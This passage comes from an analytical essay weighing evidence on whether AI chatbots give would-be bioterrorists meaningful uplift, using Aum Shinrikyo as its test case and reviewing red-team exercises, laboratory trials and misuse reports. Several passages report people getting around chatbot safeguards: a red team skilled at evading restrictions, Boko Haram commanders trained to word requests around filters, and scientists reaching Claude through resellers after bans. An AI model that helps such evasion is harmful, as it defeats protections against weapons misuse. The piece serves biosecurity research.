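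Al Mauroni, a longtime analyst of US policy on unconventional weapons, is skeptical of the whole discussion. In an August 2026 article for War on the Rocks, he and April Arnold complained that "untested hypothetical scenarios" had drowned out people who knew about such weapons and about terrorism. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni also doubts that AI companies and government agencies will ever form the partnerships some writers propose for sharing information about threats. The complaint about scenarios is a fair criticism of *Superintelligence Strategy*, but less so of Marshall and Juelich, who based their argument on interviews with people who took part in Aum's program.

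### A bomber as a counterexample

Some researchers think the skeptics greatly overestimate the importance of tacit knowledge. In a December 2025 paper for RAND, the biologist Roger Brent and the RAND researcher Greg McKelvey pointed to Anders Behring Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist whose homemade bomb killed eight people in Oslo in 2011. Breivik worked alone and had no professional training in explosives. They argued that if a determined amateur could teach himself something that difficult, assessments of AI should not assume that a lack of hands-on experience will stop another. In an earlier text written with RAND's president, Jason Matheny, and quoted in Unpublished's *AI Is Making It Easier to Build a Biological Weapon*, they conceded that some people cannot get into a suitable laboratory but said that such barriers "are falling apart."

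Breivik's case refutes the idea that complex technical work always needs a teacher. But it is doubtful that the case carries over to biology, because making explosives is chemistry, the field in which Aum also succeeded. Brent and McKelvey also chose a case that succeeded, and a fair test would count the amateurs who tried to build bombs and failed. Even Breivik killed far fewer people with the bomb he had spent months making than with guns, which he used to kill 69 people the same day.

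Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, defend a similar conclusion on biological grounds. They and their co-authors at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They argue that inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. Endo had those skills and still failed. Either the routes open to him in 1990 were harder than today's, or something other than a lack of skill stopped him. The second explanation fits what Marshall and Juelich say about organization, and it would mean that skill was not the main barrier in the case that skeptics cite most.

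### Five hurdles

Some simple arithmetic shows how both sides can cite the same case. Imagine a program that has to clear five hurdles, with a probability of 0.3 of clearing each one, and suppose the hurdles are independent, so that clearing one says nothing about the others. The chance of clearing all five is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00243, or about 0.24 percent.

Now suppose that AI advice raises the probability to 0.9 at two of the hurdles and does nothing at the other three. The chance becomes

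0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.02187, or about 2.2 percent.

With AI advice, the program is nine times as likely to succeed, but it still fails about 98 times in 100. People worried about AI and skeptics can both cite this result. If one such program started every ten years, the average wait for a success would fall from about 4,100 years to about 460. If the prospect of AI help also tripled the number of groups that tried, the wait would fall to about 150 years.

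If one of the three remaining hurdles is impassable, the chance of success is zero with or without advice. Bleek's description of Aum's failure as overdetermined, taken literally, implies a case like this. But very few real hurdles are completely impassable. If the chance of passing the hard one were 0.01, advice on two others would still multiply the chance of success by nine, though only from 0.008 percent to 0.07 percent.

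Hurdles may also be correlated, because a well-run group is likely to do better at all of them. Suppose one group in ten is competent and clears each hurdle with probability 0.75, while the other nine clear each with probability 0.25. The average at each hurdle is still 0.3, but the overall chance of success before any advice is 2.5 percent, ten times what it was with independent hurdles. Nearly all the successes come from the competent groups. If advice raises the probability of clearing two of the hurdles to 0.9 for every group, the overall chance rises to 4.6 percent, less than double. In the extreme case, where a group clears either all five hurdles or none, the chance is 30 percent and advice on two of them makes no difference.

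| Assumption about the hurdles | Without advice | With advice on two | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each 0.3 | 0.24% | 2.2% | 9 times |
| Independent, but one of the others impassable | 0 | 0 | None |
| One group in ten is competent | 2.5% | 4.6% | 1.9 times |
| Clear all or none | 30% | 30% | None |

Correlation among the hurdles can also support those who worry about AI advice. If several hurdles are high for the same reason and advice removes that reason, all of them become easier to clear. Raising the chance of clearing each of the five hurdles from 0.3 to 0.9 would raise the chance of overall success from 0.24 percent to 59 percent. Marshall and Juelich in effect claim something like this about Aum, whose poor judgment, untested products and bad equipment had common causes in secrecy and rank. Skeptics can accept the common causes and still doubt that a chatbot would have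 removed them, because Asahara himself put Endo in charge and kept him there.

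## What tests and observed use of AI show

The hurdle probabilities above are illustrative, not measured. Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure parts of AI's actual effect, usually by giving some people a chatbot and others only the internet, then comparing how well they plan an attack or do laboratory work. There is also some evidence of how violent groups and scientists already use AI.

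### Planning an attack on paper

The RAND report by Mouton and colleagues mainly describes a *red-team exercise*, a test in which researchers act as attackers and experts judge their plans. The exercise used two chatbots from the summer of 2023, so its results are now out of date.

Twelve teams of three people worked on four scenarios, one of them about a doomsday cult trying to cause a global catastrophe. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while two others also had one of the chatbots. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). A plan's overall score was the square root of its biological score multiplied by its operational score, so a plan with a 9 and a 1 would get 3 rather than the average of 5.

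Plans written with a chatbot averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for plans written without one. If chatbots made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 64 percent of the time (p = 0.64). No plan reached 7, the lowest score RAND counted as satisfactory.

A study this small could easily miss a real effect. It compared eight plans made with a chatbot to four made without one, and scores for the eight ranged from 1.98 to 5.11. Based on the published scores, the 95 percent confidence interval for a chatbot's effect runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if a chatbot raised scores by about 1.4 points or more. The exercise is therefore decent evidence against a very large benefit from those two chatbots, but weak evidence against a modest one.

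The study's results also partly reflected the chatbots' restrictions. One chatbot refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to Google. The other was more forthcoming, but its users had to spend time checking its answers.

RAND added three teams outside the main comparison, all with chatbots. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI, and their plans ranked last and third from last among the 15. The third team, whose members were skilled at getting around chatbots' restrictions, scored 5.24, the highest. RAND attributed that to the team's diligent reading of scientific papers rather than to the chatbot. Fewer experts scored this team's plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Even so, Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's members seemed to matter more than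 whether it had a chatbot, which fits Aum's shortage of suitable people.

RAND said the result showed that chatbots "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" by a non-state group. Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that this claim went too far because the teams had only written plans. He added that the same gap in scores might have been statistically significant with more participants, and that nobody could compare the results with those for other chatbots because RAND had not named the two it used. He also wanted to know why the plans failed, which cannot be determined from an average score.

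Walsh's main complaint is a fair criticism of the announcement but less fair to the report, which states that it covered only planning and that laboratory work would probably be harder. He made a similar complaint about an OpenAI test, which found that GPT-4 gave people at most mild help to find information about a biological threat. The measured benefit would have been statistically significant without a correction that critics thought inappropriate.

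Developers still run exercises of this kind. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices planned a biological weapon with help from either Beam or an existing Chinese model, Kimi K3. Those using Beam did somewhat worse. The comparison helps in deciding whether releasing one more model adds to the danger, but it does not measure how much either model helps compared with having no AI. Like RAND, Reflection notes that its result was not statistically significant and that nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

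### Putting novices in a laboratory

Danzig's team thought that Aum's biologists lacked, among other things, a feel for the work, and a written plan cannot show whether someone has that. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study of ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They attempted a common three-day procedure, five with the internet and OpenAI's o1 model and five with the internet alone.

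Three of the five participants with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favor about a quarter of the time. The results after a second attempt are unclear because the paper gives the control group's total as three of five, but its account of who succeeded adds up to two. Experts briefly helped participants who were stuck, which also makes the groups harder to compare. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the study as a trial run for the method and think detailed observation will be more useful in such work than statistical tests. In an earlier version of the study, they observed that the AI kept telling people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

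The largest laboratory experiment, whose result Parry and colleagues showed to their forecasters, is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Between June and August 2025, participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had access to AI.

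Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. Because so few finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its designers had expected completion rates of roughly 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it.

The details are somewhat more favorable to AI. People with AI did better than those without it on four of the five tasks, and more of them reached the intermediate step in 21 of the 22 that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues used a statistical model to combine all the tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. If a gain of 1.4 applied independently at five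 successive steps, it would multiply the overall chance of success by more than five. Too few people finished for the trial to show whether gains compound this way.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any chatbot. Participants with AI became somewhat less confident in it between weeks two and eight, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Keeping cells alive was easier for the novices than the researchers had expected. More than half managed it with only the internet for guidance, although the task supposedly requires a mentor and a practiced eye. This weakens the claim that tacit knowledge always stops beginners, but it doesn't show that AI helps them overcome that barrier. The novices also had a fully equipped laboratory, a choice of materials and unlimited attempts.

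### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), argue that much of the trouble in the trial was bad advice, though skeptics could read the results as confirmation that hands-on skill is the real barrier. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the tasks. The original analysis suggested that 56 people with AI had made the right choices on the computer before starting the practical work. Only 12 of them (21 percent) succeeded, which made the practical work look like the obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable design, so the success rate in that group was up to 41 percent. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes the team found.

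The 41 percent figure is probably too high, because people who got the design right despite poor advice may have been more careful or able than the rest, and so may have done better in the practical work. Still, the reanalysis makes it hard to treat the trial as a measure of tacit knowledge alone, and a repeat with current models could well find a larger benefit.

AI's advantage is much clearer when the whole task is on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent range, 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts working without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the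 novices were not getting the most out of them. The models were of about the same generation as those in Hong and colleagues' study, so newer AI does not explain the difference in results. The two studies' tasks and participants differed too much to calculate how much more AI helps on a screen than in a laboratory.

In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares also conclude that AI provides real uplift, but mostly in digital tasks, and that physical work remains a substantial barrier. They warn against directly comparing estimates from such different studies. They also point out that organized groups can pool skills and equipment to make more use of AI's information than a lone person could. Hong's novices worked alone, so the trial may understate how much AI would help a group like Aum.

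Newer systems can also do some of the work themselves. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a June 2026 RAND study by Lee, Worland and colleagues, tested seven AI agents on specialized biological software. The agents could choose suitable programs and begin to use them, so a malicious user might not have to learn how. RAND left open how well the agents can design anything with those programs and recommended further tests. Chan and colleagues describe AI systems that have directed laboratory robots through routine procedures, which could eventually make some hands-on skill unnecessary.

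AI agents have more difficulty deciding what to do after an experiment goes wrong. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a decision and asked for the next step. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had actually decided. They interpreted past results well but rarely chose the right next experiment, although a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the relevant knowledge. Laboratories do not always make the best decision, so the score measures agreement with one group of experts rather than correctness. Even so, the task is close to the problem that Endo's colleagues faced each time a release did nothing and they argued about why.

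### AI use inside a violent group

Experiments cannot show whether a secretive armed group would organize itself to use AI. The best evidence comes from interviews by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, which Marshall and Juelich cited in their argument about Aum. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two main factions. Juelich's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) dates the interviews to the summer of 2025 and early 2026. According to ADF Magazine, the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists and had last been involved with the factions in 2024.

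They said that both factions had created special AI units. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says each unit had five to 20 people. The units worked behind the front line, asked chatbots questions and turned the answers into advice for the fighters. Islamic State supplied one faction with laptops, paid subscriptions and training. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes a session for 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters, where trainers taught commanders how to phrase requests and get around safeguards. Former members said they had used AI to plan attacks, repair weapons and design explosive devices.

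Like the prison interviews about Aum, these are recollections by people who have left a violent movement. They are better evidence of how the group organized itself than of how much AI helped, because nobody can compare the factions' attacks with those they would have carried out without AI. But the interviews undermine the idea that a secretive, hierarchical group would be too rigid to seek advice from AI, since Boko Haram's leaders apparently assigned people to do this.

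The parallel with Aum is weaker on results, because a bomb maker soon learns whether advice about a bomb worked, while Aum's biologists worked for years without learning what was wrong. The accounts of Juelich's study describe conventional attacks and do not indicate that either faction made a biological weapon.

### What one AI company has seen

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five cases in which working scientists used the company's models for biological research that Anthropic considered potentially dangerous. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and it withheld the names of their institutions and countries. All five projects could have served medicine or defense as well as weapons.

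The cases show more about how researchers got access to Claude than about how much it increased their capabilities. The researchers used resellers or disguised connections to reach Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. One platform served dozens of life scientists and used other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. In another case, Anthropic's filters kept a researcher on its weakest models for weeks, and Anthropic judged that they helped mainly with clerical work on data and study plans. In a third case, a user had a stronger model draft a complete grant application in about an hour.

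Two of the five projects went largely unhindered. Anthropic says it intended this, because the filter is meant to keep novices from making known weapons, and these projects involved trained researchers working on new molecules.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial. It found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company describes its cases as evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude", but of interest in its models among state-linked researchers doing work with possible military uses. This conclusion is suitably limited, since none of the cases establishes that anyone completed a biological weapon or even tried to.

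Anthropic's cases also can't be used to estimate how often a group like Aum asks for help, because the company chose them for being notable and can see only its own service. A group running a downloaded model on its own computers would not appear in such a report. Anthropic also has an interest in its recommendation to offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to approved users.

### Which of Aum's failings the evidence covers

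The cult's failure had several causes, and the research covers them very unevenly.

| Cause of Aum's failure | Most relevant evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in scientific knowledge | Zhang and colleagues | Novices about four times as accurate with AI on computer tasks |
| Lack of hands-on skill | Romero-Severson and colleagues; Hong and colleagues | No clear benefit, with wide uncertainty |
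| Trouble working out why something had failed | Reilly and colleagues | Best agents met about 41 percent of criteria |
| Too few experts, and secrecy that kept others out | Juelich | An armed group set up AI units; benefit unmeasured |
| No harmful agent | None | Laboratory studies supplied the materials |
| Poor homemade equipment | None | Laboratory studies supplied the equipment |
| Rank, haste and a leader who overruled advice | None | No study gave participants such a leader |

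These tests leave out the most likely cause of Aum's failure, which is that the cult never had a harmful agent. RAND's teams dealt with obtaining one only on paper, and Hong and colleagues deliberately excluded both getting materials and setting up a laboratory. These limits are sensible for safety, but they mean that even a large benefit from AI in such a trial would not show that Aum could have succeeded. Laboratory trials also do not measure motive. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that groups which depend on local people for recruits and money have reason to avoid indiscriminate killing. Aum expected the world to end, so it had less reason than most groups to avoid it.

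Researchers could safely study the effect of a bad leader by giving teams a harmless laboratory task, putting someone in charge who sets impossible deadlines and rewards good news, and seeing whether a chatbot's warnings change what the team does. The existing experiments did not test anything like this. The novices in Hong's study received an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study, and they had no boss to please.
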